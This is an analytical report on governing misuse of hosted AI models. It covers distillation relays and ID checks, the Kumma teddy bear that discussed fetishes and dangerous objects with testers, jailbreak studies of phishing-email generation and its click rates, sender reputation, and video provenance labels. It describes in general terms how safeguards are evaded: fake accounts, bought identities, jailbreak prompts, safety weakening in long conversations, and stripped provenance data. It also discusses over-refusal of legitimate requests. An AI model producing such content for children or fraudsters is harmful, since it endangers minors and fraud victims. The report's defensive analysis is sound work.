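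Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington defends American companies when they train on the world's writing but calls it an attack when Chinese companies train on American models' answers. Elon Musk has admitted that his own company, xAI, trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The objection is fair about the copying, but it doesn't excuse the fake accounts, which would be fraudulent whatever the customer did with the answers.

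### Photo-ID checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts only physical documents and may ask for them when someone uses certain capabilities or during routine checks. Persona, which also checks IDs for OpenAI's security programme, holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. OpenAI also asks some ordinary users for ID.

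The checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts automatically, but they don't reveal whose requests pass through an account afterwards. Qian describes in general terms how people get around them, either with forged documents or through agents who pay real people, often in poorer countries, to complete the check. Her main precedent is Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Its verified scans sold for under $30 on the black market. The people who sell their identities may suffer most, because criminals can reuse their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts.

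Suppose a verified Claude identity also costs $30. If the account lasts six months, this adds $5 a month to the relay's costs, which is little next to a $200 monthly subscription. If Anthropic bans each account after a day, the relay needs a new identity every day, which costs about $900 a month. Photo-ID checks therefore work much better when the company also detects relays quickly.

The checks are also selective. Qian writes in her acknowledgements that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection without triggering a check. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* says the policy covers all consumer accounts, free and paid. This includes the flat-rate plans that relays split among customers, but not accounts on a cloud host. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* do require business customers to cooperate when the company asks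 about their identity and use of the service.

Team Cymru's scans, run months after the checks began, show that the checks haven't ended the trade. Without a similar count from before April, we can't tell whether they reduced it. Checking everyone would close some gaps, but would mean collecting passports and selfies from millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

Cheaper measures could target the sources of discounted accounts. Anthropic has tightened verification for its education, startup and security research programmes, which it says fraudsters exploited most. Cloud hosts could withhold free credits until a new customer has paid one or two bills. Expiring tokens would help much less here than against key theft, because a relay controls its own accounts and can renew the tokens.

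### Sharing evidence and altering answers

The September advisory's most useful recommendation is that model developers, cloud hosts and aggregators compare evidence, because distillers spread their requests across all three. If a relay uses Anthropic's own API, Bedrock and an aggregator at once, each company sees only part of the activity and may find nothing unusual. Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud hosts, and Team Cymru has sent the relays' internet addresses to the AI companies affected.

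Lists of addresses go out of date as relays move. Evidence about users would last longer, but the companies would need a way to match users across their records. OpenRouter's scrambled identities protect customers partly because other companies can't easily link them to a person. Using the same identifier for a user at every company would make relays easier to find, but would also let the companies build a record of everything that person does with AI. The companies could limit the loss of privacy by sharing evidence only about accounts that one of them has already investigated.

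According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers, for example by limiting the model's reasoning or passing requests to a weaker model without telling the user. A banned distiller knows to switch accounts, while one who unknowingly gets subtly worse data may keep paying for it. The agencies say, though, that distillers test the quality of the answers to detect such defences.

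Secretly lowering the quality of answers could also harm innocent users. The warning signs include round-the-clock use and new accounts that quickly reach their limits, but a legitimate business running automated software might show these too. It may then publish faulty code without knowing why. Customers of a relay that also carries distillers' requests would have the same problem. If the provider tells users that it has switched them to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, they can at least appeal or go elsewhere. Providers should reserve secret changes for cases with strong evidence, as the agencies do for some of the harsher measures.

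### Legal action against resellers

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describe an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They argue on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, that the US government already has the tools to go after such resellers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that in July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions.

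Export controls are the other. In its June order against Fable 5, the Commerce Department treated giving someone access to a model as an export, a position that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls novel. If courts accepted it, selling Claude into China without a licence could be an offence as well as a breach of Anthropic's terms, whenever the model was under such controls. Commerce has since lifted the order, so the position remains largely untested.

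Neither tool is easy to use against an operator in Beijing. Relays that haven't registered with the Chinese authorities also break Chinese law, but Qian finds that small ones usually go unpunished and that the government has little interest in cutting off Chinese developers' access. The American companies' own rules differ. Google and OpenAI have sold to the Singapore subsidiaries of some large Chinese companies, but Anthropic's ownership rule forbids such sales. A general ban on serving Chinese customers would therefore block sales that American companies consider legitimate, while a law against obtaining access by fraud would not.

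In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that American measures can defeat this market. They could still make it less convenient, because some of its infrastructure is in the United States. The 304 relays that Team Cymru examined most closely all ran on American servers, and a court can order a hosting company to disconnect a customer or preserve its records. Voluntary action has been patchy. After Okta reported Poison Claude, the internet company Cloudflare put a warning in front of the service's main website, but as of 16 July it had declined to act against the separate address that customers used to send their requests.

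## A talking toy bear and the role of application developers

Unlike transfer stations, which hide their customers from the model developer, most application developers work openly. They also know their users better than any other company in the chain, so the model developer relies on them to make a product safe for its audience. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, would discuss sexual fetishes at length. FoloToy, the Singapore company that makes the bear, seems to have been careless rather than malicious, so this isn't misuse in Anderljung and Hazell's sense. But someone who wanted to build a harmful product would have faced the same checks at OpenAI.

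### What the testers found

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One could not stay online, so they fully tested three: Kumma ($99); Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model; and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. The toys often answered the same question differently, so the results show what they can say but not how often they say it.

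Running on GPT-4o, its default model, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When a tester brought up drugs or sex early in a conversation, the bear usually gave a little information and changed the subject. It went much further in longer conversations. After a tester mentioned "kink", Kumma listed several kinds and asked which would be most fun to explore. It later brought up sexual role play between teachers and students, which the testers had not mentioned.

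Kumma's owners could also choose models from other companies, and the bear's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* also attributes the advice about knives and pills to Mistral's model, but PIRG's report attributes it to GPT-4o. The difference matters because OpenAI cannot see or block a Mistral model's responses to a child.

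FoloToy's chief executive, Wang Le, objected that PIRG had used words no child would use, according to AFP's *Brinquedos com IA provocam polêmica e fabricantes prometem reforçar segurança*. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask about sex as they did. The objection is much weaker for household dangers, since a five-year-old could easily ask where the knives are.

### The suspension and the return to sale

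PIRG published its report on 13 November. A day later, the group said OpenAI had told it that FoloToy had been suspended for violating OpenAI's policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw Kumma and then stopped selling all its products. FoloToy put them back on sale before the end of the month, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review".

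It is still unclear which model the bear used after that. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reported that FoloToy's settings page offered two versions of GPT-5.1, but its website still advertised GPT-4o. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that Kumma now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In January 2026, Wang told AFP that FoloToy had moved to GPT-5.

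In March OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that FoloToy's claim might be false or that the company might have opened a new account under another name. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller or cloud host, in which case OpenAI would not hold its account.

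PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025 and found it "better behaved", according to FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families*. FoloToy says it tightened its content rules in a cloud-based layer that owners cannot change. PIRG's next annual report, in November 2026, again found improvement, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026). But all seven toys in the 2026 test, apparently including Kumma, told testers where to find dangerous objects, the Vietnamese article *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* reports.

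FoloToy says it does not rely on any single model provider by default, so it could work around losing OpenAI's models. The bad publicity probably did more than the lost access to make it fix the bear. In the earlier formula, s was close to 1 for FoloToy because its settings page already offered a substitute.

### What only the application developer controls

The text OpenAI receives from a toy may not reveal that a child is speaking. An answer about sex that is unacceptable from a teddy bear might be fine in an app for adults. The application developer chooses the audience and writes the instructions sent to the model with each request. The developer can also ask for the user's age, filter answers before the toy speaks them and give parents a way to complain.

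These choices seem to explain much of the difference between the toys. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so its rocket probably used an OpenAI model as well. With the child's age set to five, the rocket refused most of the questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Kumma had no age setting. The comparison isn't conclusive, because PIRG could not determine exactly which models the other toys used.

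The application developer also decides how much of a conversation the model remembers. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Miko 3 normally forgot each question before the next one, which made it a duller companion but left little chance for the conversation to turn sexual. In 2026 PIRG found that the safeguards on a toy called the Alilo Smart AI Bunny began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and those on the GoLabs AI Panda after 30 to 40, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. The panda could resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards, so a younger child could continue an older sibling's conversation with the safeguards still weakened.

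A toymaker can deal with this cheaply by ending long conversations and starting new ones with an empty memory. Elaves, a Turkish company, told AFP that it planned to do this in its toy.

Parents can complain about a toy's conversations only if they know what it said. Curio's app gave them full transcripts, but FoloToy offered no record of what Kumma had said, although it advertised a dashboard for monitoring the child's experience. Olli, a company that adds AI to toys, told AFP that its software alerts parents as soon as an inappropriate word or phrase comes up.

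### Identifying one user without naming them

The safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends are codes that link one person's requests without naming the person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises application developers to make each code by hashing a username or email address. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the original. The same address always gives the same string, so all of one person's requests carry the same code. However, anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for a match, unless the application developer adds a secret value before hashing.

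Besides blocking a code, OpenAI can send its warnings and deactivation notices to the application developer's support staff, who can look up the account behind the code and question the user or close the account. OpenAI accepts a session code for visitors who haven't logged in, but a blocked visitor may be able to get around the block by starting a new session.

A toymaker could give each bear its own code, but blocking one bear would have done little good in Kumma's case. The user who triggered a filter might be a child, and every other bear would still have the same fault. The codes would be more useful for diagnosis. Explicit conversations from a single bear could mean that an adult was playing with it, whereas similar ones from hundreds of bears would suggest a fault in the product. If the product is at fault, OpenAI should contact the toymaker, and suspend its whole account if it doesn't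 fix the problem.

There is little public evidence of how well the codes work. In *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor reports hearing "zero anecdote" of a code preventing a ban on an organisation. That is only one person's experience, and a company that avoided a ban would have little reason to announce it.

### What the usage policies require

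OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set different rules on products for children in their terms of service. These rules are separate from any duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

- **OpenAI** does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it does let other companies build children's products on its models. Its policies require them to "keep minors safe" and prohibit exposing minors to age-inappropriate content such as graphic violence or sex.
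- **Google** forbids developers to use its Gemini API in products for under-18s.
- **Anthropic** sets a minimum age of 18 for its own chatbot. PIRG nevertheless counts it among the companies whose policies let outside developers put their models into children's products.

Google's rule is the strictest, but PIRG found at least five toys that claimed to use Gemini. It also found 20 that used OpenAI's technology, which OpenAI's rules allow if the toys are safe. OpenAI says it runs classifiers to detect harm to minors and acts against developers who break its rules. OpenAI also offers developers tools for detecting harmful content, though PIRG could not establish whether toymakers have to use them.

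For a report published in March 2026, PIRG tested how much information AI companies ask for before they sell access to their models. It signed up with five of them under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc", according to The Defender's *‘Not for Kids’*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address, a credit card and a ticked box. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

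A dishonest toymaker could answer no to Anthropic's question, but many toymakers have no reason to lie. Their answers would give Anthropic a list of products to check, and a false answer would be a clear reason to close an account. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's reports, told Landymore that she would want at least such a list if she ran an AI company. PIRG's test also suggests that a banned developer may be able to return under a new name. OpenAI has asked some organisations for government ID, which would make this harder, but PIRG did not need one to sign up.

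### Reputation as pressure

OpenAI monitors its own service, but it announced FoloToy's suspension only after PIRG had published the bear's answers. The same publicity led FoloToy to stop sales and review its safeguards. Miko's maker also improved its robot, which by November 2026 no longer tried to keep children from leaving and let parents turn off the chatbot without losing the other games. In mid-December 2025 Mattel postponed its first toy made with OpenAI, though it did not link the decision to Kumma.

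Retailers have more leverage over companies that depend on them. After PIRG shared its 2026 findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's took the toys it had flagged off their websites, KERO reports. Amazon told Denver7 (*Are AI toys safe for kids?*) that it had removed some products "to review claims". This pressure would have been less effective against FoloToy in 2025, because it sold Kumma through its own website.

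Bad publicity did not have the same effect on the Alilo bunny. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that PIRG described sexual conversations with it in December 2025, when the maker was advertising it as running on GPT-4o mini. The bunny failed again when PIRG retested it eleven months later. A company that cares about its reputation or hopes to sell to large retailers has a strong reason to fix its product after a bad report. A little-known brand may lose less by ignoring the report or selling the same toy under another name.

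### Products that nobody tests

Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand told the Federal Trade Commission in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that a search for "AI toys" on Amazon produced over 2,000 results. Many of these are probably duplicates or toys without a chatbot, but PIRG tested only seven toys that year. Email services automatically score every sender's reputation, but someone has to buy a toy and talk to it for half an hour to create a record of how it behaves. Customer reviews are a poor substitute because a parent may never hear the conversation in which the safeguards fail.

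The largest published audit besides PIRG's covers three toys. Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Curio's Grem, Miko 3 and a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu, judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate and rated AI toys "Unacceptable". Curio defended its safeguards, but the makers of Bondu and Miko did not respond to questions, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Neither PIRG nor Common Sense Media chose its toys at random, so the failure rates can't be applied to the whole market. Untested toys could well be worse, since the audits include some of the best-known brands.

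Ordinary toys show that rules alone don't solve this. US law requires independent laboratory testing for physical and chemical hazards, yet The Toy Association (2026) found that 67% of the toys it bought from the online marketplaces Temu and Shein failed at least one mandatory safety test. The association represents established toymakers, which benefit if parents avoid cheap imports, but an accredited laboratory did the testing. In early 2026 no such rule covered what AI toys say to children, and the US product safety regulator had issued no formal guidance on AI toys, according to Mondaq's *Playtime With AI?*.

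Common Sense Media announced a Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to set standards for children's AI products, test them and publish the results. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, compares the institute to the organisations that crash-test cars. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund it, which pays for more tests but may create a conflict of interest when a toy fails because of their models.

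Model developers could also test many toys without buying them. A toy's instructions usually reach the model developer with each request, so the developer could use them to simulate an hour-long conversation and look for the kind of failure PIRG found in Kumma. The simulation would not test any filter on the toymaker's own servers, and the developer would need permission to use the customer's instructions in this way. But it would cost very little per toy and cover products too obscure for a consumer group to notice.

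## Phishing email and sender reputation

Email services use sender reputation scores against spam and phishing. In phishing, the sender poses as someone the reader trusts so that the reader will give up a password, send money or open a harmful link. Language models write such messages fluently, and phishing has become a standard example in the debate over whether a developer can make a model safe at all.

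### The same email in marketing and in fraud

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that "phishing emails are just regular emails". A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent project deadline and ask them to open a link, and a real colleague could send exactly the same text. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never receives. A model would have to refuse to write all emails, including legitimate marketing, to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

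Better training against jailbreaks would not help, because no jailbreak is involved. A model that lacks the context will miss misuse and also refuse innocent requests. The two Princeton computer scientists conclude that defences should mainly be placed where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses.

The essay allows a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally put sexual images of adults made without their consent in the same group, until a reader objected that a model can't know whether the person consented. A developer can still sensibly refuse to make any nudes, because that inconveniences legitimate users far less than refusing to write emails would. The correction makes the argument less absolute than the essay's title, since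 the argument now depends on how much false refusals inconvenience legitimate users.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with many of their points but thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it. Deciding where each belongs takes care, and he finds blanket statements that rule out either approach unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor never called model training useless.

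A bigger problem for their argument is that the request sometimes does contain the context. In one of the tests described below, the prompt said the aim was to scam people for money, and the model wrote the email anyway. Refusing that request would have had almost no effect on legitimate users. AI agents may also weaken the argument, since one agent could look up the target, write the message and build the fake login page, which would let one provider see all the evidence. A careful attacker could avoid this by splitting the work between accounts or models.

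Narayanan and Kapoor considered this kind of splitting in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Researching a person and writing a persuasive email are both ordinary tasks, and the connection between them is visible only in the attacker's own software. They accept that refusals create some friction for casual misusers, but they reject giving models more information about users to help them judge intent, because a model with access to so much personal data would itself become a target.

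Their wording had changed by November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes training the model. They call resilience, roughly a society's capacity to deal with harm, the most neglected part and say it "must become central". This is easier to defend than the 2024 title, and O'Keefe could probably accept most of it. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they expect s in the earlier harm formula, the share of blocked misusers who find a substitute, to stay high.

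The security engineer Eric Rescorla similarly concludes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but that sophisticated users will turn to open-weight models.

### One fraudulent request in 10,000

When fraud is rare, even a very accurate filter can flag many more legitimate requests than fraudulent ones. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a model for help with one email, and one of them is a fraudster. If the provider's classifier catches 99% of fraudulent requests (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones (its false-positive rate), it will flag an average of 0.99 fraudulent requests and 99.99 legitimate ones, or about 100 legitimate requests for each fraudulent one.

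Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change this. To get down to one false alarm per fraud, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.01%. The alternative is to wait for more evidence. If the provider acts only when several signals all point to fraud, and each is as accurate as the first and independent of the others, the picture changes quickly:

| Signals that must all point to fraud | Frauds caught | Legitimate requests flagged for each fraud caught |
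|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 101 |
| Two | 98% | 1 |
| Three | 97% | 0.01 |

Real signals overlap, so the improvement is smaller in practice, but it is why Narayanan and Kapoor consider reviewing accounts much easier than refusing single requests. An account may have made hundreds of requests, and an analyst can sometimes match them to an attack that has already happened.

A mailbox provider has several kinds of evidence about every message, and fraud makes up a larger share of what it handles. If one message in 100 is fraudulent, the original classifier flags only one legitimate message for each fraudulent one it catches.

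### Whether models refuse to write phishing emails

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested six models with 40 prompts each, all for messages aimed at older people. Some prompts asked directly for a phishing email, and others used simple, widely known ways to get around a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) complied with one or more types of prompt at least 70% of the time. Another model graded the answers and counted a phishing email as compliance even if it came with a disclaimer.

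One type of prompt contained no sign of a crime. An example is a request for a message from a grandchild in distress who needs money quickly. The researchers counted answering these prompts as a failure, although a novelist or a bank's fraud-awareness team might want the same text. A model could improve its score on them only by refusing those people too.

The researchers then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked a link in at least one. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, including one by Claude, according to Reuters' account of the project in Carrier Management (2025). The test was not designed to compare how deceptive the chatbots were. It also included no human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on this group, but not that it works better than human-written phishing. The volunteers knew they were in a study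 of emails, which may have made them more careful.

### How AI-written phishing compares with human writing

An earlier trial did include comparisons. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities, told them only that they would receive targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the control group, which received an adapted spam message, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, and the same for emails from a tool that researched each person online and wrote to them without human help. When a person could step in to improve the tool's work, the rate was 56%.

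Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the observed 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool tailored each message. The trial is good evidence that tailored AI emails work better than ordinary spam, but weak evidence that they work as well as a human expert's. In a pilot with text messages, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 participants said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

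*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on personalised messages, which covered 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's regular awareness training. Software searched the web for each employee's email address, summarised the results into a profile and wrote a message to match, such as a conference invitation. A senior security researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand from the same kind of information, with seven minutes for each. Other employees received a generic email.

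| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by the emails sent.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate, but part of that difference comes from who received which email. Most of the generic emails went to staff for whom the search had found no public information, and these people clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 staff who did have public information, and their click rate averaged roughly 7% for the AI-written email and 5% for the human-written one. The click rate for personalised AI emails was about one and a half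 to two times the rate for generic emails sent to similar staff. Staff had received a warning that a phishing exercise was coming, so all of these rates are probably lower than they would be in a real attack.

Staff with the longest public profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised AI emails, while those with the shortest clicked on 12.7%. When the software had a lot of material, it tended to paraphrase and lose the few details that would have made a message convincing.

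AI's clearest advantage is cost. Researching and writing 4,010 emails cost about $120, or 3 cents per email and roughly 30 cents per click. The human researcher got more than twice the click rate but needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails, about half an hour of skilled work per click. An attacker targeting one particular finance director would probably still do better writing by hand, but that is no longer necessary for an attacker who wants any ten employees of a large organisation.

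Small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote the personalised emails, so no provider could have refused the requests. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models, so refusals by the leading services might still lower the quality of an attack, but they would not prevent it.

### How a mailbox provider judges a message

When a message arrives, a large mailbox provider such as Gmail or Outlook.com checks it in roughly this order, although the details differ and are partly secret:

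1. The provider looks up the internet address of the server that is delivering the message. If the server is a known source of spam, the provider can refuse the connection before it has seen a word of the text.
2. It authenticates the sending domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail (a standard called SPF) and a key for checking digital signatures on its messages (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the one in the "From" line that the reader sees. The owner can ask providers to reject messages that fail.
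3. The provider looks up how the domain and the individual address have behaved. Mail to addresses that don't exist suggests that the sender bought or guessed a list, and a domain that has never sent mail before gets little benefit of the doubt.
4. It compares the volume with the sender's usual pattern. An account that sent 20 messages a day last week and 20,000 today may have a new owner.
5. It compares links and attachments with lists of known threats, and may open suspicious ones on an isolated machine. Some providers check a link again when the reader clicks it.
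6. It learns from its users. Each time someone reports a message as spam, the sender's reputation falls, which affects where the next message lands.

If a fraudster emails a bank's customers with the bank's real domain in the "From" line, the message fails DMARC, and the email provider rejects it if the bank has asked for that. If the fraudster instead registers a domain that looks like the bank's, the message can pass every authentication check because the fraudster owns that domain. But the domain is new, and the provider will notice if thousands of strangers suddenly receive mail from it and some of them complain.

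Since February 2024, Google has applied stricter rules to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use all three authentication standards, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing email and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, or 15 reports per 5,000 messages. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed for Outlook.com in 2025.

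None of these steps depends on who wrote the text. Providers also scan the wording, which is the part of the system that AI weakens. Heiding and Lermen point out that filters that recognise text from earlier attacks are less useful when a model can write every email differently. A fraudster can also test drafts against the same models that a defender uses. Heiding and Lermen consider proof of the sender's identity a stronger defence and suggest requiring identity checks for anyone who buys a domain name.

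AI can help with the scanning too, though the evidence so far is thin. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged no legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%, and a filter with a rate anywhere near that would be unusable in a real mailbox.

### Where the sender checks fail

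Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Even so, up to 15 million a day get through. The Braunschweig experiment suggests that emails like the ones it used could be among them. When the researchers exposed 3,949 of their emails to the university's commercial spam filter and threat detection system, the defences flagged one. This is strong evidence that the wording did little to identify the emails as phishing. It is weaker evidence about sender reputation, because the emails came from a server that the university already used for training and had exempted from its filter during the campaign. Czybik and colleagues also note that filtering for the repeated sender names would have exposed the campaign.

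Sender reputation makes bulk fraud expensive even when AI writes the emails for almost nothing. Suppose a lookalike domain costs $10 and providers block it after 100 messages. The domain adds 10 cents to each email, over three times what the AI costs. If they block it after ten messages, it adds a dollar, and if one reader in ten clicks, each click costs about $10. A scam that earns a few cents per message would lose money at that rate, but the expense is trivial for someone trying to divert a company's payments.

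Small, targeted campaigns are hard to catch because they may finish before the sender has any reputation to lose. Readers are also less likely to report them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails and found the more personalised ones, and those with more credible senders, less suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite the security company Barracuda Networks, which says that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

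Email from a hijacked account passes most of the checks. If a criminal gets into a supplier's real mailbox and asks a customer to pay the next invoice into a new bank account, the message comes from the right domain, with a valid signature and a good sending record going back years. It may contain no link. Investigators class this fraud as business email compromise, which has the highest median losses in the complaint data cited by *Engineered Persuasion* (2026).

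Fraudsters without a hijacked account often pretend to be insiders. *PiMRef* (2025) collected phishing emails in decoy mailboxes and found that many claimed to come from the recipient's personnel department or mail system. An email provider can catch these because they arrive from outside the organization. The researchers also replied to the senders, posing as cautious recipients, and found that the attackers rarely put effort into their responses. AI could change this, since a model can cheaply keep up a friendly conversation for weeks before mentioning money.

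Once the conversation moves to the telephone or a chat app, the mailbox provider can't see it. American phone companies now digitally sign many caller numbers, which is roughly equivalent to signing an email domain, but not all networks support this and a signature doesn't show that the caller is honest. Phone companies also don't normally listen for fraud. According to US Federal Trade Commission data cited by Heiding and Lermen, reports of high-loss impersonation scams among people aged 60 and over rose more than fourfold between 2020 and 2024.

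Nobody can say how much AI adds to losses from online fraud. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to it in 2024, about $33,000 for each of the 147,000 victims. That total covers every kind of online fraud, and many victims never report. *Engineered Persuasion* cites a count of just over a million phishing attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, which also doesn't separate AI-written messages from the rest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI.

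### After the click

Some phishing emails will always get through, so Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the damage a click can do. An organisation can require a second proof of identity at login, give each account only the access its owner needs and separate its networks so that an intruder can't move freely between them. A hardware security key is particularly useful against fake login pages because it won't work at the wrong web address.

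Studies disagree about whether anti-phishing training works. Staff at Braunschweig clicked on 5.3% and 7.0% of the emails in two exercises in 2024, and on 4.1% of similar generic emails in a later experiment. The drop may reflect better awareness or just more people being on holiday. Training people to spot clumsy generic messages may also do little against personalised ones.

All this moves the burden of defence from the companies that sell models to mailbox providers, employers and recipients. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the burden, though they see no legal tool that would make them. Heiding and Lermen propose legal duties to monitor for misuse and possible civil liability when inadequate safeguards lead to losses. Liability could encourage the companies that did worse in their test to catch up with the others, but a victim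 would have great difficulty proving that a model wrote an email, and more difficulty proving which one.

A bank can sometimes stop the loss even after every earlier defence has failed. One volunteer who clicked in the California study, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

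## Labels on AI-generated video

Social media platforms have tried labeling AI-generated video to tell viewers how it was made. A label blocks nothing, so it burdens legitimate users much less than a refusal to generate the video does. But it helps only if the generator marks the video, the mark survives until the video reaches a platform, the platform shows viewers a label, and the viewers notice it and believe the video less as a result.

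### How a generator marks a video

OpenAI released the app for Sora, its video generator, on 30 September 2025. At launch, Sora videos had both a visible logo and invisible provenance data, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025).

The provenance data follows C2PA, a standard named after the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Sora writes a short record of having generated the video and computes a hash of the file, a value that changes if anyone alters the video. OpenAI then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use a free tool to check whether the signature is OpenAI's and whether the video still matches the hash. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry when it changes the video.

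This record is hard to forge but easy to lose, because it is stored alongside the picture and many ways of copying a video leave it out. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the data, but another ordinary way of saving the video did not. Storm-2139's relay stripped similar data from images made on Azure.

Some Sora videos may never have had the data. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* describes a user's tests of Sora 2, which found none in videos with the visible logo, the only kind that most users could download. OpenAI had said that all Sora videos included it. The two tests may have involved different subscriptions, or OpenAI may have changed something between them.

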